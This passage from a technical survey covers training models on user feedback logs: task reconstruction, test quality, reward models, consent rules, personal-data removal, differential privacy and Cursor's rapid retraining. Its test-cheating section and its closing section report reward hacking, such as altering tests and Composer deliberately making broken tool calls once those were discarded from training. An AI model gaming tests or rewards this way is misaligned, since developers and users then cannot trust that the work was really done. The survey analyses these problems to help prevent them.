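Scoring each step by the result that follows it can also penalize the wrong step. In the duplicate-rows session, the second script exited without errors, so a judge could reasonably vote +1 on the step that wrote it. The user complained after the assistant's closing message, so that message would get the −1 even though the fault was in the script.

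Wang and colleagues tested the system on school mathematics problems with three users simulated by the language model Qwen3-32B. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before the model's first reply suited the user three times in a row. Mem0 and Cognee store notes about the user and leave the model's weights unchanged.

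| Method | Three users share one model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining votes and hints clearly beat using either alone. But when each user had a separate model, as in a personal assistant, the combination was no faster than keeping notes. The users' wishes were also easy to check; the teaching assistant, for instance, counted any reply of at least 100 tokens as detailed. None of this shows how well the system would learn from real people or from the results of their programs.

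Other experiments, run in sandboxes with eight attempts per task, did use execution results. Adding the judge's votes on individual steps to the final outcome raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 on competition mathematics with a tool. For an agent that operates a computer screen, accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.33, although the team measured this on the training tasks. Votes on individual steps are most useful in long tasks, where it is hard to tell from the final result which of 30 steps went wrong.

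### Rebuilding real sessions

Developers can turn recorded work into sandbox tasks, which keep the real requests and allow repeated attempts. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 11,260 public coding sessions, about half of them from SWE-chat, and produced 109 tasks.

Simple rules first removed sessions that lacked several user messages, code edits or a recognisable public project. A language model then rejected tasks that nobody could repeat on an isolated machine, such as deploying software or anything that needed private passwords. For the remaining sessions, an agent restored the project to its earlier state, worked out how to run its tests and wrote new ones.

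The user's later messages also can't always be replayed, since a message like "it dropped the header" makes no sense if the new agent has kept the header. Wu and colleagues therefore have a language model play the user. After each of the agent's turns, this model either stays silent or sends a message, based on what the original user wanted and what the new agent has done. In paired comparisons, people mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

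A judge model scores the finished code against a list of goals that the team fixed before any agent tried the task. The judge can run tests, but the team did not rely on tests alone because some enforced accidental details of the original solution and others required things nobody had asked for. The list also has faults. Only 78% of the 93 recorded solutions passed, and about a third of the unmet goals were things a code change cannot show, such as explaining a bug to the user.

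Across seven models, those that solved more tasks tended to need fewer corrections (correlation −0.92). Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs with an average of 1.38 corrections, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% with an average of 2.17. Seven models is a small sample, but the result supports using the number of corrections as a rough measure of quality when no test is available.

### Undoing a merged change

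*Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the effect of a merged pull request from a project's current code. If somebody fixed a crash two years ago, the method puts the crash back into today's version, and an agent has to fix it. Because today's version already runs, there is no need to restore an old environment.

The simplest way is to apply the old change in reverse, which produced 95 of the 900 finished tasks. When the code had moved, the software found the matching block and replaced it, producing another 190. A coding agent rebuilt the remaining 615. For each task, the relevant tests must pass on the working code, fail once the method removes the change, and pass again after a repair. Other tests must pass throughout, so that the damage is limited to the intended fault.

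Change2Task produced its 900 tasks from 1,130 candidates that already had usable tests and a working environment, so its yield isn't comparable to the 1% for SWE-Together. Four coding agents tried both versions of each task and solved 41.1% of the originals and the same share of the rebuilt ones. The outcomes on the two versions matched 89.7% of the time, while unrelated outcomes with the same success rate would match about 52% of the time. The method cut setup time by 58%, but total spending fell by only 11%.

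A merged pull request shows the change a project accepted, but not the conversation that led to it. Qi and colleagues write the task description from the pull request and the code, so it may be clearer than the original request. SWE-Together keeps the vague requests and the corrections, but has to discard 99% of the sessions to do so.

### What large public logs add

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions already visible on GitHub, whatever their outcome, to include the failures that SWE-chat tends to miss. The dataset covers 635,886 runs of GitHub's cloud agents in 40,565 public projects. It records prompts, reasoning and 28 million tool calls with their results, and links them to the pull requests that followed.

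A researcher can use it to compare what agents did before successful and unsuccessful pull requests, or to find out which error messages agents usually recover from. A developer could also search it for tasks to rebuild. Nobody has put these logs through the SWE-Together process, so the yield is unknown, but 1% of the 363,624 separate tasks would be about 3,600.

The logs are less suitable for direct training. Almost all the runs come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot, and a quarter of them have no record of which model was in use. The data would be off-policy for any other model. Richards and colleagues also did not collect the commits, and the comment or instruction file that prompted a run is often missing from its record. Without that context, it can be hard to tell whether the agent did what it was asked to do.

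### Missing, weak and unreliable tests

Most everyday requests, such as for a script that removes duplicate rows, have no test, and nobody will write one. One alternative is to reward a model when its code change resembles the one a human developer made. Zhou and colleagues describe SWE-RL, which does this, and point out that it favours one solution over others that may work equally well.

A model can also write the missing tests, but bad tests make results worse. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. An agent based on the open model Qwen-3.5 solved 61.2% of them without extra tests, 57.3% with tests written by the same model, and 65.3% with tests written by OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

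Only 22.2% of the weak tests behaved correctly, failing on the faulty code and passing on the official repair. When one agent writes both the repair and the test, it may overlook the same case in both, such as an empty list, and the repair will pass. Tao and colleagues therefore have a separate agent write the test without seeing the repair, and they prevent the repair agent from changing the test. After they trained each agent for its role, 62.2% of the tests behaved correctly and the pair solved 72.6% of the problems. The trained repair agent alone solved 68.3%, so the tests accounted for about 4 points of the total gain.

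Tests written by people can also be wrong. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in 2026. Wu and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the remaining problems had tests that rejected correct solutions or required behaviour the task didn't specify.

Other tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes fail without any change to the code, perhaps because a website responds slowly. Even occasional false failures disturb training. If a test wrongly fails 5% of the time, a group of four correct attempts has a 19% chance of containing at least one false failure. In such a group, GRPO scores a single false failure at −1.73, the same as a real failure. Qi and colleagues run their tests repeatedly and reject unstable tasks, which catches the worst cases. But a test with a 5% failure rate would fail at least once in three runs only 14% of the time.

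### Passing the test without doing the job

Training on tests also encourages behaviour that the tests don't check. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed that the model began to leave long trains of thought in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the command line. The company watches for such habits and adds rewards or penalties when they appear, though this corrects only the habits that someone notices. For example, the company penalises the model for making a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished.

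The most direct way to cheat is to change the test. ExecCritic prevents this by freezing the tests, and Change2Task rejects solutions that alter protected files. Private tests, as in RLEF, make it harder to write code that merely reproduces the expected outputs. None of these measures helps if the test checks the wrong thing. A test that counts the remaining rows would accept the script that dropped the header if whoever wrote the test had also forgotten about the header.

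Tests can also miss side effects. An agent can fix a bug and pass every test, but also delete a folder or send a message to a customer. In training, Cursor filters all internet traffic to control which requests may leave the sandbox. This protects outside systems, but training then rarely includes the consequences of actions that affect them. SWE-Together has a similar gap because it excludes work that depends on live services. Agents in real use do interact with such services. In AgentLogs, GitHub operations such as reading issues and posting comments make up 3.8% of tool calls, or about a million calls.

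### Adding a learned score to the tests

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, respond to some of these problems with a reward model that reads an agent's entire attempt and estimates the probability that it solved the task. They trained the model on attempts that tests had labelled as successes or failures. During reinforcement learning, they add its score $s$, between 0 and 1, to the test result:

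$$r=\begin{cases}1+s & \text{if the tests pass,}\\ s & \text{if they fail,}\\ -0.5+s & \text{if the agent did not finish.}\end{cases}$$

Partial scores help when every attempt gets the same test result. If four attempts all fail, tests alone score each one zero, which gives training no reason to favour any of them. If their partial scores are 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3, and training favours the only attempt above it, the one that seemed closest to working.

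An agent trained with a reward that combined test results and a learned score solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. That gap is only 15 of the 500 problems, but the agent trained with the combined reward also did better on four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Training on the learned score alone worked about as well as training on test results on those four. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on the learned score alone improved faster at first but did worse later.

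Training with a poor scorer was much worse than training without one. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, but one often gave high scores to failures and low scores to successes. Training with that version became unstable and eventually collapsed. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an agent trained with a badly calibrated scorer reached 15.0%, compared with 30.0% for one trained with tests alone. A developer therefore has to check how well the scores match real success rates, as well as whether the top-ranked attempt is usually right.

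The combined reward cannot correct a wrong test result. An attempt that passes gets at least 1 and an attempt that fails gets at most 1, so a bad solution that passes the tests still outranks a good one that fails them. The scorer also learned from test results and may have learned their mistakes.

Once trained, though, it can score an attempt that has no test, including a single attempt on a user's machine. Shum and colleagues tried it only on benchmark problems. In the duplicate-rows session, it would have to detect the missing header by reading the script.

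## From raw logs to a training set: permission, personal data and filtering

The duplicate-rows session contains an error, a complaint, an edit and a thumbs-down. It also contains a customer list, with details of people who may never have used the assistant. Before a developer can train on the session, somebody has to check that the user allowed it, remove the customers' details and make sure the rest is still useful.

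Most conversations never reach the training set. The table follows one million conversations from a week at an imaginary company that sells an assistant to consumers and businesses. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Change | Conversations left |
|---|---|---|
| Collect one week of logs | – | 1,000,000 |
| Exclude business and API use | −400,000 | 600,000 |
| Exclude consumers who refused training or used a temporary chat | −150,000 | 450,000 |
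| Restore conversations that those who refused chose to rate | +1,000 | 451,000 |
| Remove conversations that users have since deleted | −11,000 | 440,000 |
| Drop conversations too personal to clean | −40,000 | 400,000 |
| Drop bots and near-duplicates | −60,000 | 340,000 |
| Drop conversations without usable feedback | −270,000 | 70,000 |
| Drop feedback that applies only to one user | −35,000 | 35,000 |
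| Set some aside for testing | −5,000 | 30,000 |

Only 3% of the conversations remain, and more than half of the original million disappear before anyone considers their quality. (API use means that another company's software sends requests to the model directly.)

### What companies take by default

The three largest chatbot developers have different rules for consumers:

| Company | Training on consumers' chats | How to refuse | Storage |
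|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Settings, privacy portal or Temporary Chat | No fixed period in its training policy |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it | Privacy settings or an incognito chat | Five years with permission, otherwise 30 days |
| Google | On for adults until the November 2026 update | Activity settings or a temporary chat | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read |

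An opt-out usually applies only to future data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that after a user opts out, new conversations will not be used for training. A separate setting controls training on the full environments in which its coding agent, Codex, works, and opting out in ChatGPT does not change that setting.

Anthropic gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose whether it could train models on their conversations (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If a user later deletes a conversation, Anthropic won't use it for future training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also use conversations flagged for a safety review to train the models that enforce its rules, even without the user's permission.

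A single Google setting, Keep Activity, used to control both whether Gemini saved a user's chats and whether Google could train on them. The anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) reports, from Google's help pages as of 8 November, that the setting was on by default for adults with personal accounts. Nine days later Google announced separate controls, so that people can keep their history and still refuse training.

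The new default is less clear. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reports that training is off by default. On 2 December, however, AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker* still listed Gemini as training by default. Google was introducing the update over several weeks, which may explain the conflict, or the new default may not apply to existing users. For people who turn history off, the update also extends storage from 72 hours to about two months.

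AI Policy Log lists 15 of the 27 tools it tracks as training on user data by default, including GitHub Copilot, Meta AI and Claude. Anthropic describes a choice for Claude users, which could also be accurate if the setting starts switched on. Refusing may be hardest at Meta. The newsletter theslowai, in *Your Data Are Training AI, and Silence Counted as Yes*, reports that Meta offers no on/off switch. People in Britain and the EU can file an objection, while Americans have effectively no opt-out.

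### What a rating button sends

Rating a response can override a user's earlier choice to opt out of training. If a user gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Under the August 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a user who sends feedback with Keep Activity off also sends the last 24 hours of chats, including any files and data from connected apps in those chats.

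Clicking thumbs-down in the duplicate-rows session could therefore send the customer list as well as the faulty script. On Gemini, it could also send a question the user had asked that morning about a rash. The company gets the context it needs to interpret the rating, but many users probably think they are sending only the rating.

### Why business data is usually missing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train on business customers' conversations by default. For qualifying work accounts, Google requires permission or instruction from the organisation rather than the employee who typed the message. The exceptions are again mostly deliberate feedback. Anthropic may train on a commercial conversation if someone reports it with the thumbs button, and OpenAI lets organisations share feedback, test data or API traffic for training.

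There are good commercial reasons for this, since a company's prompts can contain trade secrets, unreleased code and information it has promised its own customers to protect. Some customers want to store the logs themselves. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in November 2026 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

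European law is another reason. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a provider that handles personal data for a business must normally follow that business's instructions. If the provider uses the data for its own purposes, such as training a model for everyone, it becomes legally responsible for that use.

### What European law requires

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. A chat that has been separated from the user's account is still covered if the text reveals who wrote it. The law also protects other people mentioned in the chat, so the customers on the list have rights even though only the user clicked "allow".

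A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Google relies on consent to train on recordings from Gemini's voice mode, but on "legitimate interests" to improve its models with chats. To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh that aim. Users don't have to agree in advance, but they have a right to object.

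The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interests can justify developing an AI model if the company passes all three parts of this test. One consideration is whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way, which favours training on ordinary complaints about an answer over training on 24 hours of unrelated chats.

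A company needs an additional justification, such as explicit consent, to use information about health, religion, sexuality and certain other subjects. This requirement is difficult for chatbot companies to meet because users mention these subjects without warning.

The GDPR also gives people a right to have data erased in many circumstances. A developer who deletes a chat from a log has no simple way to remove its influence from the weights of a model already trained on it. Under the Board's opinion, regulators judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, which requires that the chance of getting someone's personal data out of it, on purpose or by accident, be insignificant. Otherwise the GDPR continues to apply to the model, so careless cleaning of the logs can create legal obligations that last as long as the model does.

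### Finding and removing personal data

Email addresses and card numbers have recognisable forms, so simple patterns can find most of them. Names are harder to find because a word like "Paris" may be a person or a city, so developers use language models to judge such words from their context. Passwords and access keys look like random strings, but so do many harmless identifiers in code, and replacing one of these identifiers by mistake can break a program.

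Once a detector finds a name, the software has to replace it. A generic marker is simple but can make the feedback useless. Suppose a user writes, "You spelled her name Jonson, but it's Johnson." If the software replaces both spellings with "NAME", the complaint makes no sense. Replacing them with two spellings of an invented name would protect the person while still showing the spelling mistake.

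Even an accurate detector will miss a lot in long conversations. If it finds each personal detail 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all five details in a conversation is

$$0.95^5\approx 77\%.$$

Out of 100,000 such conversations, about 22,600 would still contain at least one personal detail. Raising the detection rate to 99% would reduce that to about 4,900. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they reduce or obscure personal information before training, but their policies give no error rates.

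Public logs suggest that the problem is common. WildChat's creators ran an automatic removal tool before releasing the conversations. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found identifying information in 48% of WildChat's translation requests and 16% of its code-editing requests. These percentages count affected requests rather than missed details, so they are not the tool's failure rates. They also show that translation requests need close checking, since people paste in whole letters, including everybody's names.

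Removing names doesn't make every conversation anonymous, because a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job can together identify someone. Mireshghallah and colleagues also found detailed accounts of drug use and sexual preferences that contained no standard identifier. In the funnel, the company drops 40,000 conversations because removing all the revealing details from them would leave nothing to learn from.

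### How a model can repeat a rare string

Language models sometimes reproduce their training data word for word. Most text follows patterns a model can learn, but no general pattern predicts a stranger's phone number. If training makes a model more likely to produce that number, the model must have stored some of it.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data. Some contained names and contact details, and some had appeared in only one training document.

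Repeating text in the training data greatly increases the risk that a model will reproduce it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a sequence seen ten times in training about 1,000 times as often as one seen once.

Training on feedback can limit how much text is exposed, because developers usually train the model to produce the answer, not the prompt. If a user pastes in a customer list and asks for a script that removes duplicate rows, the script needn't contain any customer's name. But if the user asks for the deduplicated list itself, the answer will contain every name, and training the model to imitate a corrected version will make it more likely to produce each of them. Developers therefore have to remove personal data from answers and their corrected versions as carefully as from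 users' messages.

Developers can test for memorisation by planting a harmless secret. They add an invented seven-digit code to the training data, then compare how likely the finished model considers that code and every other possible code. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), who introduced this test in *The Secret Sharer*, call the result exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of possible codes})-\log_2(\text{rank of the planted code}).$$

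There are 10 million seven-digit codes. If the planted one ranks tenth, its exposure is about 20 bits, and an attacker could find it with ten guesses. If the model has learned nothing, the code will typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit. Low exposure is reassuring only for strings that appear as often and in the same way as the planted one.

### Limiting what training learns from one person

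Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on finding every name. It limits how much the trained model can change when one person's data enters or leaves the training set. For two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only by that person, and any set $S$ of possible trained models, the training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$P\big(M(D)\in S\big)\le e^{\varepsilon}P\big(M(D')\in S\big)+\delta.$$

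A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the user's session was in the training data. If we ignore $\delta$, studying a model trained with $\varepsilon=0.5$ can raise that estimate to at most 62%, compared with 88% for $\varepsilon=2$.

To achieve this, the developer calculates each person's contribution to an update and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size, $C$. The software adds up the contributions and then adds random noise:

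$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{u=1}^{n}g_u\min\left\{1,\frac{C}{\|g_u\|}\right\}+\text{noise}\right).$$

Here $g_u$ is the change that user $u$'s data would make to the weights, and $n$ is the number of users in the batch. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the noise in any one direction is typically about 1. A single user's contribution disappears in the noise, but 100 users who make the same complaint can together move the model by up to 100 in one direction, and the noise then hardly matters.

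Differential privacy suits learning from complaints that many people share, but it can hide a serious fault that affects only three people with an unusual file format. Lowering $\varepsilon$ makes this worse, because it requires more noise or less training.

Differential privacy can greatly reduce a model's performance. Google used it throughout the initial training of VaultGemma, a small language model released in 2025, with $\varepsilon$ at most 2. Google's tests detected no memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. The loss is usually much smaller when a developer applies differential privacy only to the feedback, because the developer can start with a model that already has general abilities.

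VaultGemma's $\varepsilon$ applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. For someone who contributed 50 sequences, the same reasoning gives a bound of $\varepsilon=100$, which is practically no guarantee. To provide a guarantee for each person, a developer has to know which conversations came from the same user. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with the person's other conversations. This protects users from casual identification but makes a guarantee for each person harder to provide.

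According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, before training on chats personalised with connected apps, the company either reduces the personal information in them or applies techniques such as differential privacy, except when it is dealing with abuse or harm. Because Google may do either, users don't know whether differential privacy's mathematical guarantee covers their chats, and without a value of $\varepsilon$ they couldn't tell how strong it was.

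Federated learning leaves the raw data on the user's device. The device calculates a change to the model, and a central server combines the changes from many devices. Google made the method well known with its phone keyboard in the late 2010s. The model changes can still reveal personal data, so Google later added differential privacy.

Federated learning is better suited to small models, or to small adapters that personalise a model running locally. A large chatbot gains less from it because the chatbot's weights don't fit on most phones and the provider has to receive the user's messages anyway to answer them. Federated learning also prevents the developer from reading the examples, so any filter for bots or misunderstood complaints has to run on the device.

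### Removing noise without removing failures

After removing personal data, the developer has to remove records that would distort training. Accounts that send requests at exact intervals all night or ask hundreds of benchmark questions in order are probably automated. Training on those questions would also spoil the benchmark as a test. Automated traffic can still be useful. The developer can't learn anything from a program's "Thanks!" if it follows every answer, but an error the same program returns from running the model's code may be valid.

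Near-duplicates need a measure of similarity. A common method splits each text into short overlapping runs of words and calculates

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{runs that appear in both texts}}{\text{runs that appear in either text}}.$$

If two requests each contain 40 different runs and share 36 of them, the similarity is $36/44$, or 82%. A developer who sets the threshold at 80% would keep only one of the requests. Removing near-copies reduces memorisation and stops a popular homework question from dominating the training set. The developer should still record how many copies there were, since a fault that 10,000 students encounter deserves more attention than one that affects a single student.

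Some people's judgements also deserve more weight than others'. If several people independently judge whether an answer is right, and each is right with a known probability $p$, the best weight for a person's vote is

$$w=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A person who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and a person who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one person at 90% outweighs five at 60%. A person who is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

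Estimating $p$ is difficult when each user has rated only a few answers. Someone who has been right three times out of three would have an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. A developer can avoid this by adding imaginary past ratings, say seven right and three wrong. The estimate becomes 10 out of 13, or 77%, with a weight of 1.2. In coding, tests can show which ratings were right. In ordinary conversation, developers often can't check the ratings, so the weights may mainly reflect how much people agree with the developer's model. None of this protects against people who rate dishonestly.

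Rare positive examples, such as Meta's hearts, also need careful handling. Suppose a developer has only 1,000 hearted answers in a million and wants to raise their share to about 10%. Keeping all 1,000 and sampling 9,000 of the other 999,000 answers is safer than copying each hearted answer about 100 times, which would train the model repeatedly on the same private conversations. To recover the true rate, the developer counts each of the 9,000 sampled answers as 111.

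The most damaging filters remove failures. Suppose an assistant completes 700 of 1,000 coding sessions successfully. Half of the 300 failures end in a crash before the assistant writes a final message, and a filter discards them as incomplete. The apparent success rate rises from 70% to 82%:

$$\frac{700}{1000}=70\%,\qquad \frac{700}{850}\approx 82\%.$$

If a developer discards all failed sessions, the training set will include too few of the situations in which the model most needs to improve. The model may also learn that crashing carries no penalty. When Cursor discarded invalid tool calls, its model began to make them on purpose. A developer should remove a session if the company's own server caused the failure, but otherwise keep it and label it as a failure.

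### Correcting for who gives feedback

Even a clean log can overrepresent some groups of users. Suppose experts and beginners each receive 100,000 answers, and experts comment on 1% of theirs while beginners comment on 0.1%. The log then contains 1,000 comments from experts and 100 from beginners, so experts supply about 91% of the comments even though they received only half of the answers.

If 60% of experts' answers and 90% of beginners' answers are satisfactory, the true average is 75%. The log gives a different result:

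$$\frac{600+90}{1000+100}\approx 63\%.$$

To correct this, the developer divides each comment by the probability of receiving it. An expert's comment stands for 100 answers and a beginner's for 1,000:

$$\frac{600\times100+90\times1000}{1000\times100+100\times1000}=75\%.$$

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on 100 beginners. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. By this formula, the 1,100 weighted comments are about as informative as a random sample of 364.

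This correction works only if satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to comment. Suppose dissatisfied beginners comment on 0.5% of their answers and satisfied ones on about 0.056%. Beginners as a whole still comment on 0.1%, but 50 of their 100 comments are now complaints. With the same weights, the weighted average becomes 55%, although the true figure is still 75%.

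Adjusting for expertise cannot correct this bias, because satisfaction determines who comments. Morandi and Viswanathan found the same problem with rating buttons. A small random survey is more useful here than a large number of volunteered ratings. If 400 randomly chosen users all responded, a developer could measure a satisfaction rate of 75% to within about 4 points. Non-response can bias a survey too, but the developer knows whom they asked and can send reminders.

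Weighting also becomes unstable when a group almost never comments. If a third group received 100,000 answers and left one comment, that comment would count for a third of the final average. Developers often cap such weights, accepting some bias so that one person doesn't decide the result. Large weights are even riskier in training than in measurement, because they can make the model learn too much from one conversation and undermine any limit on how much one person can influence it.

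The developer must also know who belongs to each group. Most products don't record expertise, so the developer has to infer it from the messages. The right weights also depend on the purpose. A developer measuring user satisfaction should weight beginners in proportion to how much they use the product, but one looking for errors in legal advice may want to give most of the weight to lawyers.

### People the log cannot represent

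Permission rules make the training data differ from actual use in ways that weighting often can't correct. In the funnel example, if half of the company's 400,000 business conversations and a tenth of its 600,000 consumer conversations concern programming, then programming accounts for 260,000 of the million, or 26%. If 40% of the consumer conversations about programming come from people who opt out of training, only 36,000 of the 450,000 permitted conversations concern programming, or 8%.

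The company could count each of those conversations about four times to restore the original share. But a hobbyist's website may have little in common with a bank's payment system, and if the permitted data contains no payment systems, weighting can't make up for the gap. The company would have to ask some business customers to share data, as OpenAI does, or build tasks that resemble their work, though businesses that volunteer may not be typical either.

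Ratings can distort the data in the opposite direction. In the funnel, people who refused training re-enter the data through 1,000 conversations that they rated. If the other consumers rated 3,000 of theirs, those who refused would account for 25% of all rated conversations but only 0.2% of the permitted log. They would therefore influence a model trained on ratings much more than one trained on follow-up messages. A developer who combines the two signals has to weight them separately.

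The default setting can matter more than any filter. In the funnel, an assumed quarter of consumer conversations drop out because the user opts out of training or chooses a temporary chat. If training were off by default and only 5% of consumer conversations came from people who turned it on, there would be 30,000 permitted conversations instead of 450,000. At the same rates of loss, about 2,000 would reach the training set instead of 30,000, all from people interested enough in the product to change a setting.

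## Running the feedback loop across a large user base

The company in the previous section's example spent a week collecting logs before anyone filtered them. By the time a model trained on such logs reaches users, the model that produced them may be several versions old. Cursor tries to cut this delay to hours. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described how the company retrains Composer, its coding agent, on users' reactions and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. (At the end of November Cursor became Grok Build but kept its agent harness, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

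### One five-hour cycle

A cycle starts in the editor, which records what users do with Composer's work. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens of these interactions and turn the users' reactions into rewards. The training system then adjusts all of the model's weights and saves a new checkpoint. Cursor tests the checkpoint, partly on CursorBench, the benchmark built from its own engineers' sessions. If nothing important has got worse, Cursor releases it, and its users begin to generate data for the next cycle. If the user with the customer list complained about her missing header, her complaint could affect other people's scripts about five hours later.

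The short cycle limits what can count as feedback. Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, which is soon enough, but a bug someone finds the following week comes too late for the cycle that produced it.

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5 among people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. The last column lists other possible causes of each change.

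| Measure | Change | What could cause it without better code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% | Fewer attempts at risky edits |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | More users who leave without comment |
| Latency | −10.3% | Less thorough work |

Cursor doesn't report starting rates, number of users, test length or margins of error, or say how long an edit had to last. It also doesn't say whether the percentages are relative. If 10% of follow-ups were dissatisfied before, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would leave 6.9%. The change in latency must be relative, so the other two probably are too, which would make the gains modest. They could still be real, because Cursor has a lot of traffic. At a starting rate of 10%, about 70,000 independent follow-ups per version would be enough to distinguish a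 relative fall of 3.13% from chance.

The most important missing figure is the number of edits. If a model attempts only safe edits, a larger share of them will persist, just as Cursor Tab's acceptance rate could rise because it made fewer suggestions. Composer learned to avoid risky edits at one point, as described below.

### Why old data misleads

Policy gradient methods need answers from the model that is about to change. Suppose an old version wrote an answer of 200 tokens, and the new version gives each of those tokens a 1% higher probability. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, so the ratio between the versions is

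$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=1.01^{200}\approx 7.3.$$

A developer can correct for this by counting the answer 7.3 times. On average the correction is exact, but any single estimate becomes unstable. Suppose a log contains ten answers, one with a weight of 7.3 and nine with a weight of 0.3. The weights add up to ten, as they should, but the effective sample size from the previous section is only

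$$\frac{(7.3+9\times0.3)^2}{7.3^2+9\times0.3^2}\approx 1.8.$$

If the user who received the heavily weighted answer clicked the wrong button, the update would mostly follow that mistake.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Stable Asynchrony* how this ruins training. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on competition mathematics, using answers from up to ten updates earlier. The effective sample size fell until a few answers dominated each update, and then accuracy dropped abruptly. To prevent this, they reduce the step size in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size and use a baseline designed for old data. In a task with tools, this let them train on answers two updates old and match the best accuracy of ordinary training in 42 hours instead of 105.

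Developers can also correct each token separately, which avoids the long product. But *VESPO* (2026) points out that this only approximates the correction for the whole answer. Capping large weights makes the estimate steadier but biased.

Cursor mostly avoids the problem by collecting nearly all its data from the version it is about to update. Jackson and colleagues add that speed also matters because old data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose yesterday's log shows that Composer asks too few questions. Ten updates on that log will push it towards asking more, even if it was already asking enough after the second.

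### Why noisy rewards need large batches

Fresh data can still be noisy, because people delete good code when plans change and keep bad code they haven't read. Suppose each kept edit scores +1 and each deleted edit −1, but users delete 30% of good edits and keep 30% of bad ones. The difference between the average scores of good and bad edits shrinks to $1-2\times0.3=0.4$ of its true size, while the random variation stays about the same. The developer then needs about $1/0.4^2\approx6$ times as many edits to measure the difference with the same relative precision. If both error rates are 40%, the factor is 25.

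Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, estimate how closely an update based on $B$ attempts points in the ideal direction:

$$\text{expected agreement}\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

An agreement of 1 means the direction is exactly right, and 0 means it is unrelated to the right one. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much the direction varies between attempts, and $c$ is the agreement that unlimited data would give. If $\nu$ is 10,000 and $c$ is 1, a batch of 100 attempts gives an agreement of 0.10, a batch of 10,000 gives 0.71, and a million gives 0.995. Wei and colleagues use $c$ to account for errors introduced by the training method, but consistent errors in users' reactions have the same effect, so if most users reward flattery, a larger batch teaches the model flattery more precisely.

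*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of attempts and a given baseline, the update is least noisy when each attempt answers a different request. Live traffic has this advantage already, but the developer still has to find a good baseline. A company with fewer users could train a value function to supply one, since Wei and colleagues found in more than 1,200 training runs that value functions were most useful with small batches.

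### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer's deliberately broken tool calls, mentioned earlier, arose while Cursor was discarding such examples from training. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how discarded examples could affect the model, but the policy gradient offers a possible explanation. When Composer makes valid calls on a task it usually fails, training makes those calls less likely. Broken calls then become more likely, because training never lowers their probability directly. On easy tasks, valid calls usually succeed, so this doesn't happen. Cursor removed the advantage of broken calls by counting them as failures.

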